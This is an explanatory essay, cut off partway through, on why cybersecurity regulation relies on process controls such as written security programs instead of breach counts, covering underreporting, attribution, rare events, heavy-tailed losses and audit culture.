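# Why scarce security outcome data pushed cyber regulation toward process controls, and whether AI safety faces the same pull

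## How a security rule can be written and what each kind must measure

Cybersecurity regulation requires organizations to protect their computer systems and the information on them. Most of its rules concern what a firm does, such as assessing its risks, training its staff, limiting access to its records and documenting all of this. Few concern results, such as how many breaches the firm suffers in a year or how much money they cost. Governments writing safety rules for artificial intelligence face a similar choice between regulating conduct and regulating results, but the worst harms from AI have not happened, so regulators cannot count them.

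Under the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards*, which took effect in July 2001, each bank "shall implement a comprehensive written information security program". A bank without one violates the guidelines even if it has had no breaches. The board of directors must approve the program. The bank must identify the threats it can reasonably foresee, judge how likely and damaging they are, and consider a list of measures such as encryption and background checks on staff, adopting those it concludes are appropriate. It must test its main controls as often as its own risk assessment suggests, and management must report to the board at least once a year. That report should discuss any breaches, but the guidelines set no maximum number, so a bank with a sound program may comply despite having several.

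Regulators ask for a written security plan rather than a low breach rate, even though US policy has officially leaned toward regulating outcomes for decades. Dempsey (2022), in *Cybersecurity Regulation*, traces this preference back at least to 1993, when President Clinton ordered agencies to specify performance objectives, where feasible, instead of required behavior. Presidents of both parties later reaffirmed this principle.

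### The types of rule

An *outcome measure* is a count or size of the harm a rule exists to prevent, such as breaches per firm per year or money lost. A *process control* is a required safeguard, procedure or document that an auditor can confirm exists, such as the bank's written program.

A *performance-based rule* sets a measurable result and leaves the method to the firm. One example is the US rule on child-resistant caps for medicine bottles. When children aged 42 to 51 months try a cap, at least 85 percent must fail to open it within five minutes. An adult then demonstrates how to open it, and at least 80 percent of all the children must still have failed after five more minutes. The eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, contains the whole procedure, including the tester's script. Testing starts with 50 children. The cap passes if no more than three open it in the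 first five minutes and no more than five by the end. It fails if at least eleven open it in the first five minutes or at least fifteen by the end. Any result in between requires testing another 50 children, up to a total of 200. (According to the Federal Register (1995), an earlier version of the test used a fixed 200, and Dempsey still gives that figure.) The test does not dictate how to build a cap, and the CPSC, the consumer safety agency in charge of the rule, does not approve designs before sale.

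The result of the cap test is a proxy for poisonings of children under five, so it is not strictly an outcome measure. The proxy works partly because four-year-olds are easy to sample and much the same from one decade to the next, unlike the people who attack banks. Dempsey doubts that anyone would adopt a binding rule to "prevent unauthorized access by 85 percent of attackers".

A *management-based rule* requires a firm to assess its own risks, plan for them and document what it does. The bank guidelines are management-based, and so is the Safeguards Rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which covers financial institutions under the agency's authority. The rule's text, *Standards for safeguarding customer information* (eCFR, 2002), requires a written information security program with safeguards that fit the firm's size, its activities and the sensitivity of its customers' data. The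 program must be designed to protect against unauthorized access, but the rule sets no threshold for how much unauthorized access would count as failure.

A *prescriptive rule* names the specific technology or action required. For example, US pipeline regulators require operators to install cathodic protection, generally a low-voltage electric current that keeps the outside of a steel pipe from corroding. Dempsey also gives a security example, a provision in a set of federal goals for critical infrastructure that calls for accounts to lock automatically after five or fewer failed logins. The government titled that document "performance goals", but the provision specifies a mechanism and includes no measure of how well it works.

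*Process rule* covers both management-based and prescriptive rules, since both require means and leave results unmeasured. Sources differ on what counts as performance-based. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 study of high-hazard industries, notes that some professionals apply the term to a rule that only requires a management program. Healey (2023), in *Which Cyber Regulations Fit Which Sectors?*, applies it to a 15-day deadline for installing critical software patches, from a since-replaced pipeline directive, because a regulator can measure compliance. Dempsey treats the same kind of deadline as prescriptive. His usage is more helpful here because installing a patch is an action by the firm, which may or may not prevent anything.

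The National Academies chapter also describes a design that fits none of these labels, where the law sets a general duty to avoid harm and makes the firm pay if harm occurs. US employers, for instance, must keep workplaces free from recognized hazards. The security equivalent would be a fine for every breach. The regulator would not have to choose an acceptable breach rate in advance, but someone would still have to find out about the breaches.

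Under a process rule, an auditor can establish that a firm has a password policy, but it takes more work to judge whether the policy is good or whether anyone follows it. Dempsey warns that compliance can easily become a matter of whether the document exists. *Checklist compliance* means meeting the audited items without regard to whether risk falls.

US bank regulators have lately tried to shift their examiners' attention away from paperwork in general. In August 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation finalized standards that direct examiners toward material financial risks, according to Sanneh (2026) in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the agencies contrasted such risks with "process and documentation concerns". The top Democrat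 on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap their recent limits on supervisory criticism, arguing that the limits could obstruct the oversight that rising AI-enabled risks call for, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. An examiner who gives less weight to a bank's security paperwork needs some other evidence of how secure the bank is.

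### Which rule suits which industry

Much of the writing on cyber rules builds on a framework from *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), which divides a firm's activity into planning, acting and output. Management-based rules intervene at the planning stage, prescriptive rules (which the paper calls technology-based) at the acting stage, and performance-based rules at the output stage. All three types ultimately aim to change the output. The best stage to intervene depends on what the government can find out, and at what cost.

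The choice between a performance-based rule and a prescriptive one depends mainly on two conditions. The first is how cheaply the regulator can measure the output it cares about, or a proxy that tracks that output well. If measurement is cheap, a performance-based rule is viable and will usually cost less than a prescriptive one, because each firm can look for its own cheapest solution. The second condition is how alike the regulated firms are, meaning both that most of them run similar operations and that their technology stays fairly stable over time. If firms are alike, the regulator can find one good solution and require it of all of them.

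| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms varied or technology changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Output cheap to measure** | Performance-based or prescriptive | Performance-based |
| **Output costly to measure** | Prescriptive | Management-based |

The physical safety of pipelines, an example Dempsey borrows from the National Academies, shows how one regulator can use every type of rule at once. Corrosion threatens all steel pipes in much the same way, so the regulator prescribes cathodic protection. Excess pressure can burst a pipe, but the safe limit varies with the steel, wall thickness and fabrication method, so the regulator supplies a formula for the maximum operating pressure and leaves the design to the operator. The risk that a farmer will hit a pipe with a plow depends on who lives and digs nearby, so the regulator requires each operator to write and run its own damage prevention program.

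Coglianese and Lazer take their cases from industries where measurement is hard and firms differ. US meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff" that is poor at detecting microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to analyze the hazards at every stage of production, identify the points where they could control each hazard, set their own limit for each point and keep records. Chemical plants came under a similar regime after the 1984 accident at Bhopal in India, which killed more than 2,000 people. Since 1992 US firms that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals have had to work out what could go wrong in each process, write operating procedures and undergo a compliance audit every three years. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals is weaker. Firms must draw up a plan to use less of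 them and have a state-authorized planner certify it, but they do not have to carry it out.

Information security seems to fall in the same part of the table. Firms run very different systems, the technology changes quickly, and attackers adapt to defenses. For these reasons, Healey concludes that management-based rules may fit security better than performance-based ones. He also holds that performance-based rules work best where firms are alike, a condition that Coglianese and Lazer attach mainly to prescriptive rules. The disagreement matters little for banks, which would not be alike enough to meet the condition in either case.

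A regulator does not always have to wait for harm to measure output. Coglianese and Lazer point out that it can work out a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from what goes into the plant, without a detector. A *lagging indicator* measures past harm, such as last year's breaches. A *leading indicator* is measured before harm occurs and predicts how likely or severe the harm will be, as the share of children who open a cap is supposed to predict poisonings. So a regulator with no usable breach counts could in principle still write a performance-based rule for security if it had a leading indicator it trusted.

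### What a performance-based rule needs

Dempsey reads the literature as consistently showing that a performance-based rule works only if the agency can specify, measure and enforce the result. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, argues that the case for such rules remains largely theoretical despite their popularity. He adds that they can create their own problems, especially when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance.

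Specifying the result is harder than it seems, even for medicine bottles. The first child-resistant caps met their standard but were also hard for many adults to open. Some of those adults then left the bottles open, which raised the risk of poisoning. Coglianese calls this tunnel vision in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, his summary of the article for The Regulatory Review. For most types of package, 90 percent of a panel of adults aged 50 to 70 must now also be able to open one within five minutes, then open and properly close a second within a minute. Air bag tests needed a similar correction. Regulators first used dummies the size of an average man, and the bags that passed killed numerous children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents.

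Measurement failed in the Volkswagen case. The carmaker's diesel engines met the US emissions limit in the laboratory because onboard computers apparently detected the test equipment. The cars appear to have emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as everyone assumed from the legal limits, and this went undetected for seven years. Regulators learned of it only because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road, as Coglianese recounts in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. He adds that in the 1990s the US government accused makers of truck engines of doing much the same, and that they disputed the charge and settled.

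New Zealand had perhaps the most expensive failure of performance-based regulation, ending up with as many as 90,000 leaky and moldy buildings. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate of $11.3 billion in liability and reports that earlier reviews blamed the performance-based building law.

Coglianese chose these cases as warnings, so they cannot show how often performance-based rules fail. He grants that gaming and fraud can afflict any type of rule, and he does not want regulators to give up on performance standards. Still, the cases are worrying for anyone who wants to regulate breach rates. An outsider could catch Volkswagen by measuring the exhaust from a borrowed car. A bank that had to stay under a breach limit would gain as much from overlooking a breach as from preventing one, and an outsider would find it much harder to catch.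 Regulators have specified few security results, and those tend to be ones they can time, such as a 2003 target for certain financial firms to recover from a disruption within two hours.

### Three explanations for process rules

In Coglianese and Lazer's framework, the regulator asks banks for a plan because it cannot easily measure the result and cannot name one set of safeguards that would suit every bank. But the framework identifies which rule would serve the public best, and Coglianese and Lazer assume for the sake of analysis that governments want to choose that rule. It does not establish why real regulators chose as they did. The three main explanations for their choices differ on how much the missing data mattered.

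The first explanation is that regulators turned to process controls because they could not get outcome data and had nothing else to check. Firms underreport breaches, and severe losses are rare. The losses also have a *heavy tail*, meaning that a few huge events make up much of the total, so a quiet year is weak evidence of good security. *Attribution* is also difficult, whether that means tracing an incident to its attacker, a harm to its incident, or a change in incidents to a particular control.

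The second explanation is that process rules suited both the firms that had to comply with them and the officials who had to enforce them, and might have prevailed even with excellent breach data. This explanation drops the assumption that regulators act in the public interest.

The third is that the data were missing because governments never collected them. Coglianese and Lazer treat the cost of measuring output as fixed when a regulator picks a rule, but a legislature can lower that cost by requiring firms to report the data. In 2022 Dempsey was still calling for a federal bureau of cyber statistics, which would match reports of attacks and *near misses* with information about the defenses in place. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because a remaining safeguard or luck stopped it.

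## The view that breach data cannot show who is secure

A regulator that wanted to cap breaches would have to set a limit and then find out which firms had exceeded it. Dempsey thinks regulators struggle to set the limit. Unless they are prepared to say how far short of perfection a firm may fall, he writes, "there is nothing to measure". But a regulator could easily set one, such as one serious breach per bank every five years. The case for process controls is much stronger if nobody could tell from the available breach counts which banks were meeting the limit.

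### Breaches that nobody counts

The number of breaches that go unnoticed is hard to estimate because nobody has a list of them. Starting in 1992, staff at the US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) got around this problem by trying to break into the Defense Department's own computers over the internet and recording how the targets responded. GAO's *Information Security* (1996), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, covers 38,000 of these test attacks. DISA got in 65 percent of the time, or about 24,700 times. The targets detected 988 of these break-ins and reported 267 of those to DISA.

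That works out to one report for every 93 successful break-ins, or one for every 142 attempts. GAO gives the ratio as 1 in 150, which its summary correctly describes as a share of all attacks but the body of the report mislabels as a share of successful ones.

Most of the gap arose because the targets did not notice 96 percent of the break-ins. But they also did not report almost three quarters of those they noticed, even though they had no customers to lose and would only have been telling colleagues in the same department. The department's policies did not yet require them to report. A private firm has more reason to keep quiet, because publicity can drive customers away. A victim who expects the police never to catch the attacker may also see no point in calling them.

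Defense installations also reported real attacks: 53 in 1992, 115 in 1993, 255 in 1994 and 559 in 1995. Reports roughly doubled each year, and GAO concluded that attacks were doubling too. But when fewer than one attack in a hundred leads to a report, the tenfold rise could also come from administrators noticing and reporting a larger share of attacks. DISA estimated that there were up to 250,000 attacks in 1995. At one report per 142 attacks, 559 reports would correspond to only about 80,000, so DISA's estimate must rest on some further assumption.

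The Air Force ran similar tests on its own systems and did better at detecting and reacting to them. Defense officials credited its larger and more experienced response team. If Congress had ranked the services by reported attacks, the Air Force's better detection would have hurt its ranking.

A ranking by reported breaches can make a firm look worse after its security improves, even if every firm reports honestly. Suppose a firm suffers ten breaches a year, detects 20 percent of them and reports every one it detects, for a total of two. It then spends heavily on security, cuts its breaches to five and raises its detection rate to 80 percent, so it reports four. Its reported total has doubled even though its breaches have halved. In general, a firm that halves its breaches will look worse whenever it more than doubles the share it detects. Fewer breaches and better detection often go together,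 because a firm that starts to take security seriously tends to buy tools that detect breaches as well as tools that prevent them.

The Pentagon figures are 30 years old, and detection has presumably improved, but more recent evidence suggests that many victims still don't report attacks. In January 2023 the US Justice Department revealed that FBI agents had spent seven months inside the systems of Hive, a gang that used ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). The agents passed decryption keys to hundreds of victims, so the FBI knew unusually well who they were. Its director estimated that only 20 percent had reported a problem to law enforcement, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023). Ransomware attackers demand payment, so nearly all of the other 80 percent must have known about the attack and not reported it to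 law enforcement, though some may have told a regulator or an insurer.

Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, cite a much lower figure of about 3 percent for the share of incidents that become public. It comes from comparing two US datasets, one of more than 30,000 cyber insurance policies and any claims on them, and the other of more than 100,000 publicly reported incidents. The rate of insurance claims divided by the rate of public incidents, for firms of a given revenue, measures how many incidents stay hidden. This ratio is about 100 for firms with the lowest revenue and close to 1 for those with the highest.

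So the 3 percent figure mostly reflects small businesses, which make up the great majority of US firms. The company database behind the estimate also contains far more tiny firms than the US census does, so the estimate probably overstates secrecy among small firms. Undetected breaches bias it in the opposite direction because they lead to no claims. For a large bank or pipeline operator, the same model implies that most incidents costly enough to claim for do become public. This counts against the view that regulators had nothing to count, because they worry most about large firms.

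Official counts for critical services are also incomplete. UK regulations require operators of essential services, such as water companies and hospitals, to report any incident with a significant impact on the service. Ali and Hicks used freedom of information requests and found 30 reports of cyber incidents under these rules in 2024. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre classed 89 incidents as significant or highly significant over a slightly earlier twelve months. Ali and Hicks infer that about two-thirds of serious incidents may escape the reporting rules.

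The true share could be smaller, since the center also deals with organizations that the rules do not cover. Reporting thresholds also vary. An English hospital must report an incident that puts more than 50 patients at risk of clinical harm, while one threshold for online services is the loss of more than 750,000 user-hours of availability. The department responsible for energy received no reports that year, which could mean excellent security, a high threshold or unreported incidents.

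Reporting delays distort trends even when the reports eventually arrive. *Modeling reporting delays in cyber incidents* (2023) points out that recent incidents are always underrepresented in public databases because people need time to discover and disclose them. Incidents therefore seem to be declining in the latest years whether or not they are. A regulator that introduced a rule and checked the database two years later could easily credit the rule with a drop that would disappear as the late reports came in.

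GAO responded to the Pentagon's figures by recommending more process. It wanted the department to mandate routine risk assessments, prompt repair of known weaknesses, damage assessments after each intrusion and reports of all security incidents. By August 1997 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had issued an instruction that covered all four. None of GAO's recommendations set a target for the share of test attacks that could succeed, although DISA had measured that share across 38,000 trials. Those trials had shown how little the incident reports were worth, and they provided a better measure because they didn't rely on anyone to notice or report an attack. Medicine bottles are tested in much the same way, by having children try to open them.

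### Tracing a breach to a cause

Even a breach that is discovered is hard to interpret. In the spring of 1994, two hackers made more than 150 intrusions into Rome Laboratory, an Air Force research center in New York State. They hid their route by going through phone switches in South America and commercial sites on both US coasts, and the Air Force did not notice for at least three days. When GAO reported on the case two years later, investigators had caught only one of the two hackers and did not know what had happened to the data the pair had copied. Air Force officials thought at least one of the hackers might have been working for a foreign country.

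A regulator can count breaches without knowing who the attackers were, but the count alone does not show how secure the victims were. A laboratory breached by a foreign intelligence service may still have excellent security, which is unlikely if the attacker was an amateur. Dempsey makes a related point about a 2022 directive that told pipeline operators to prevent unauthorized access to critical systems. He doubts that its drafters meant operators to stop every attacker, however advanced or persistent, since no operator could do that. A fair limit on breaches would have to allow for the attacker's skill, which often means knowing who the attacker was.

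The financial cost of a breach is no easier to measure. The Air Force put the cost of the Rome Laboratory attacks at just over $500,000, mainly for staff time, repairs and lost use of the computers. That figure left out the value of the copied research because laboratory officials did not know how to estimate it. One of the compromised projects had taken more than three years and $4 million.

When breaches expose personal records, the harm usually falls on the people in those records, and someone has to trace it back to the breach. GAO's *Personal Information* (2007) looked for identity theft resulting from the 24 largest breaches reported in the news media between January 2000 and June 2005. Three appeared to have led to fraud on existing accounts, and one to the opening of new accounts in victims' names. GAO found no clear evidence of identity theft from 18 others and could not gather enough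 information to judge the remaining two.

Identity theft is hard to link to a particular breach, so GAO avoided concluding that most large breaches are harmless. In about 65 percent of the identity theft complaints that the FTC received over an eleven-month period, the victim did not know or did not say how the thief had obtained the information. Thieves may also hold stolen data for a year or more before using it. The harm from breaches can also be overestimated, because people who receive notice of a breach often blame it for any oddity they later find on a credit report.

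Even the size of a breach can be in dispute. In 2005 a hacker broke into CardSystems, a company that processed credit card payments. FTC staff alleged that the breach had compromised data on tens of millions of cards, while a company official told Congress that it involved 239,000 accounts. Harm was easier to trace in a much smaller case at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, where the victims all worked for the agency. A former intern's access to staff records led to an estimated 27 cases of identity theft and more than $425,000 in fraudulent loans. Investigators have the least hope of connecting an individual loss to its source in breaches with millions of victims, which are the ones regulators would most like to measure.

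A regulator choosing which safeguards to require would benefit most from evidence linking each safeguard to a change in the number of incidents. Hosting providers, which rent out server space for websites, are a good place to look for this evidence. Criminals often break into ordinary websites and use them for phishing, tricking visitors into giving up passwords or card numbers. Outsiders can see the phishing pages and add them to public blacklists, so the incident count does not depend on what providers choose to admit.

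In 2013 the security company McAfee ranked the Netherlands third in the world for hosting the servers that criminals use to control infected computers. A leading Dutch news organization called the country a paradise for cybercriminals, and the matter reached parliament. The Dutch hosting industry replied that the country ranked high because it hosted so many websites. Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues (2017) describe this dispute in *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* and test the industry's defense using phishing counts for 45,358 hosting providers worldwide. They found that structural features such as size and type of business explained 84 percent of the variation in those counts.

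They then gathered more detail on a subset of 105 closely matched providers. Additional features, including the popularity of the websites and the prices the provider charged, explained 77 percent of the remaining variation. None of these features directly measures security, although a provider that charges more may also spend more on it. The Dutch parliament could learn a lot from the raw counts about where websites were hosted, but very little about which providers were careless.

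A companion study, *Herding Vulnerable Cats* (Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues, 2017), measured security directly by scanning 442,684 web domains at 1,259 providers for 15 indicators, such as whether the software was up to date. A provider's size alone explained 71 percent of the variation in phishing and 71 percent of the variation in malware (sites that infect their visitors). Adding four factors condensed from the 15 indicators raised these figures to 76 percent for phishing and 74 percent for malware. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of field studies, reports only the 3-point gain for malware and attributes it to tens of indicators.

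Security can matter a great deal even if these numbers don't show it, because providers vary so much in size that size outweighs almost any other factor. The median provider in the sample hosted about 10,000 domains and the largest about 33 million. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues also estimated the effect of security with size held constant. Providers in the top tenth for web application security, a factor that mostly reflects up-to-date software, had about a quarter as many phishing incidents as those in the bottom tenth. That difference is very large by the standards of safety regulation, but raw counts would not show it.

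Adjusting the counts can mislead, though. The same team first compared each provider's phishing count with the number of its sites that ran an outdated content management system (software such as WordPress for building and editing websites). After the team adjusted for size, providers with more outdated systems had more phishing, as expected. But when the team also adjusted for the total number of sites running such a system, whether outdated or not, the effect reversed, and providers with more outdated systems appeared to have less phishing.

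This is probably because websites with a content management system are more complex and attract more attacks, however well their owners maintain them. A regulator using only the first analysis would have required updates because of a spurious result, while one who also accepted the second might have discouraged them. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues did not trust either result, and combined the indicators because they saw them as signs of a provider's general effort on security. Their fourfold difference is therefore weak evidence for any single safeguard on the list.

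### Too few events, and a few enormous ones

The study of 1,259 hosting providers could draw on about 49,000 phishing domains from a single half-year. Serious breaches at banks or pipeline operators are much rarer, and most firms a regulator examines will have had none.

The rule of three estimates the highest yearly breach risk that is consistent with a clean record. Suppose a firm has the same probability *p* of a serious breach every year, the years are independent and every breach comes to light. The probability of no breaches in *n* years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would make the clean record less than 5 percent likely, so the upper limit on *p* is the value for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so this upper limit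 is about 3/*n*.

For a bank with ten clean years, the rule gives an upper bound of 30 percent a year. (The approximation is rough for such a small *n*, and the exact bound is 26 percent.) A bank could therefore go ten years without a serious breach and still have a one-in-four chance of one next year. To show that its risk was below 1 percent a year, it would need about 300 clean years. A regulator could get 300 firm-years much faster by watching 300 banks for one year, but the result would describe the group's average risk and would not identify the careless banks. If only half of all breaches became known, the bound would double to 6/*n*.

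Comparing two groups takes even more data. Imagine that a safeguard cuts the annual risk of a serious breach from 2 percent to 1 percent, which would be a splendid result. A regulator wants to confirm this by comparing firms that have the safeguard with firms that lack it. The standard formula for the number of firm-years needed in each group is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

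where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two risks. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the regulator an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of this size. With risks of 2 and 1 percent, the answer is about 2,300. A hundred firms in each group would have to keep their security arrangements unchanged for 23 years, while attackers and technology moved on around them.

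If half of the breaches go unreported in both groups, the reported rate falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and the regulator needs about 4,700 firm-years of data per group to detect the difference. More data can solve that problem, but it cannot solve the worse one that arises if the safeguard also helps firms notice breaches. Suppose firms without the safeguard report 40 percent of their breaches and firms with it report 80 percent. Both groups will then have a reported rate of 0.8 percent a year, and the regulator will be unable to tell that one has half the risk of the other, however many more reports it collects.

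These sample sizes depend heavily on how rare the event is. By the same formula, detecting a fall in the annual incident rate from 40 percent to 20 percent takes only about 80 firm-years per group. Regulators could therefore learn much about common incidents, such as an employee falling for a phishing email, from modest records. But success against common incidents may not predict success against catastrophic ones, which are the main reason for the rules.

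Counting events also ignores how much each one costs, and the costs are extremely uneven. A common model for such losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a loss exceeds some amount *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α. Here *m* is the smallest loss the model covers, and a lower α means a heavier tail, so large losses are more likely. The average loss is *m* × α/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise.

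| Exponent α | Median loss | Average loss | Losses above 100 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.6 × minimum | 3 × minimum | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 1.8 × minimum | 6 × minimum | 0.4% |
| 1.05 | 1.9 × minimum | 21 × minimum | 0.8% |
| 0.7 | 2.7 × minimum | infinite | 4% |

When the exponent falls from 1.2 to 1.05, the median loss barely changes, but the average rises from 6 to 21 times the minimum. Nearly all of the increase comes from losses so rare that a regulator may not have seen one yet. The exponent is also hard to estimate. The standard error of the usual estimate is about the exponent divided by the square root of the number of losses. With 100 well-recorded losses and an estimate of 1.2, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.96 to 1.44. The average loss is infinite at the low end of that range and a little over three times the minimum at the high end.

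An infinite average means that the running average of losses never settles, because eventually a loss arrives that is far larger than all the earlier ones combined. In practice, losses have a ceiling, such as the value of the firm or the number of people whose data it holds, and the average then depends mostly on where that ceiling is.

Researchers disagree about how heavy the tail is, partly because they measure different things. The heaviest tails come from counting the personal records exposed in each breach. An early estimate of the exponent was about 0.7. In a later model, it falls from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, with breach size capped at around 200 million records. However, GAO's 18 very large breaches with no known identity theft suggest that record counts are a doubtful guide to harm.

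Some datasets of financial losses also yield exponents below 1 for most kinds of incident, which implies an infinite average loss, although the tail seems to be getting lighter over time. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) instead finds a finite expected loss in complaints to the Gendarmerie Nationale, a French police force. Insurers need the expected loss to be finite to offer coverage at all. *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* (2016) measures the effort one large organization spent resolving 60,767 incidents over more than six years. The exponent was about 1.5, which implies a finite average but an infinite variance. The distribution became less skewed over that time, which suggests the organization was getting better at containing its worst incidents.

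These findings may all be correct for their own data. People who complain to the police may include few giant corporations, collections of publicized incidents overrepresent spectacular ones, and a single organization can spend only so many hours on one incident. The Pareto model is also open to question, because it can be very hard to distinguish from a lognormal distribution over the range of losses that any one database covers. A lognormal distribution is also highly skewed, but its average is always finite.

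An insurer setting a premium needs to know who is right. The dispute matters less to a regulator trying to tell good firms from bad, because even with an exponent of 1.5, a firm's losses in any one year mostly reflect whether it happened to have a large loss.

### Why evidence adds safeguards more easily than it removes them

If breach data cannot show which firms are secure, they may also be unable to show which safeguards are a waste of time. Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, has argued that the difficulty is partly logical. Breaking into a system shows that it is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, since the next attack might succeed.

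To refute the claim that a particular safeguard is necessary, a critic would have to produce a system that is secure without it, but nobody can observe that a system is secure. Suppose a firm has never made its staff change their passwords every 90 days and has gone ten years without a known breach. A defender of the password rule can reply that the firm has been lucky, and the rule of three shows that luck is a good explanation. Or the firm may have suffered breaches without noticing, like most of the Pentagon's targets. A new attack can always justify adding a safeguard to a list of necessary ones, but on Herley's argument no observation can justify removing one, so the lists should tend to grow.

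Existing lists of controls differ widely in length. Dempsey counted 26 controls in the FTC's rule, 36 in the 2022 pipeline directive and 110 in a federal standard for government contractors. The spreadsheet of controls for the government's own systems has 1,190 rows. We would expect such differences if nobody could show that the longer lists include unnecessary controls. But Dempsey compared different lists at one point in time, so his counts are not evidence that any of them has grown.

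Lists of required security measures do occasionally shrink. The first version of the pipeline directive required allowlisting, which means letting only preapproved programs run on a computer. The Transportation Security Administration dropped the requirement from the 2022 version under pressure from the firms that would have had to comply. Herley's argument still holds, because it concerns what evidence can do, but the example shows that political pressure can remove a requirement.

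The best reply to Herley is that regulators need to know roughly how much a safeguard reduces risk and what it costs, not whether it is necessary. Evidence can raise or lower those estimates. A clinical trial cannot prove that a drug never helps anybody, but it can show that any average benefit is too small to justify the price. Likewise, a few thousand firm-years of decent data could refute the claim that a safeguard halves the rate of serious breaches. Regulators can then replace a safeguard that repeatedly shows little effect with one that shows more, without anyone having to prove that a system is secure.

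*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* tries to produce a ranking of this kind. It combines 18 studies of real organizations, several of them based on insurance claims. It ranks reducing the attack surface (the parts of a network that outsiders can reach) as the most effective measure and prompt patching as the second. The review bases its case for field evidence partly on Herley's own work. He and Van Oorschot warned in 2017 that a proof about a mathematical model guarantees nothing about a real system unless the link between the two is equally rigorous. So Herley's position leaves room for evidence, provided that it comes from real attacks and tests a claim that could turn out to be false.

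The reply works better for common breaches than for rare ones. Phishing and other common incidents provide samples large enough to rank safeguards, if researchers can deal with confusions like the one over outdated website software. For a catastrophic breach that hits one firm in a hundred each year, the same method needs thousands of firm-years of honest reports, and there is little to stop Herley's ratchet.

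Most of the 18 studies either come from industry or appeared after 2020, and an academic review published in 2021 still concluded that the evidence could not show which safeguards reduce harm. US bank regulators issued their security guidelines in 2001. If they had looked for a ranking of safeguards by effectiveness or a reliable breach rate, they would have found very little.

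## Whether missing data or institutional interests produced process rules

The bank regulators of 2001 would have found little useful evidence on breaches, but they may not have looked for it, and officials with no interest in breach rates might have written the same guidelines. Cases where officials had something to measure can help separate these explanations. If regulators write process rules because they lack data, they should set measurable requirements wherever they can, and keep them. If process rules serve the people subject to them, measurable requirements should tend to disappear once those people object, even where measurement is easy.

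### Who benefits from a process rule

A firm that has to run a suitable security program can choose measures that fit its existing systems and budget. After a breach, its head of security can point to an approved plan, a defense that a limit on breaches would not allow. Auditors and consultants can charge for reviewing the plan. A regulator can confirm that the plan exists without investigating anything, which matters a great deal to a small office. In 1996 GAO noted that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees information security across the federal government, had a "relatively small staff" for the job.

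*The Audit Society* (1997), by Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, is the best-known account of the auditors' role. It describes how audits spread through British hospitals, universities and local government from the 1980s. Auditors can't watch everything an organization does, so they inspect its internal system of controls, and the organization learns to build systems that are easy to inspect. Power called these audits "rituals of verification" because they reassure outsiders whether or not the work improves. When an organization fails despite clean audits, people usually demand better audits, so the practice continues.

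Lauren Edelman, a sociologist at Berkeley, found something similar in US employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but didn't specify what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with written policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, all of which can exist in a company that still discriminates. Judges increasingly accepted these structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped to define what the law required of them. Ari Waldman, a law professor, argues in *Privacy Law's False Promise* that companies now do the same with privacy officers, impact assessments and long paper trails.

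Edelman's case counts against the idea that missing data produced process rules. Large US employers have had to report their employees' race and sex to the government since the 1960s, so symbolic compliance developed in a field with plenty of outcome data. But a workforce can be unbalanced for reasons other than the employer's discrimination, so the figures had an attribution problem much like the one with breach counts.

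*Enforcement of Cybersecurity Regulations* (Dempsey, 2023) describes a 2011 FTC order that required Twitter to have an outside assessor review its security every two years. In 2020 an employee fell for an attack that led to a major breach, yet the assessor's report for 2019 to 2021 found that Twitter's controls met or exceeded the FTC's requirements. Twitter's former security chief later alleged that more than half of its 8,000 employees had privileged access to live systems and sensitive user data, a flaw the FTC had complained about in 2010. One breach is weak evidence of bad security, but if the allegation is true, an assessor should have caught access on that scale.

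Firms that assess themselves can be just as unreliable. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general looked at ten contractors, all of which had certified that they met the department's security requirements or had a plan to meet them. Seven did not enforce multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

These examples show that paperwork can satisfy a regulator without making anything secure, but not that regulators chose it for that reason, since people often benefit from arrangements they never asked for.

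Thaw (2014), in *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation*, offers more direct evidence about intentions. Regulatory capture normally means that an agency has come to serve the industry it regulates, and most people consider it a failure. Thaw argues that US legislatures "deliberately encode regulatory capture" into cyber rulemaking, and that they are right to do so.

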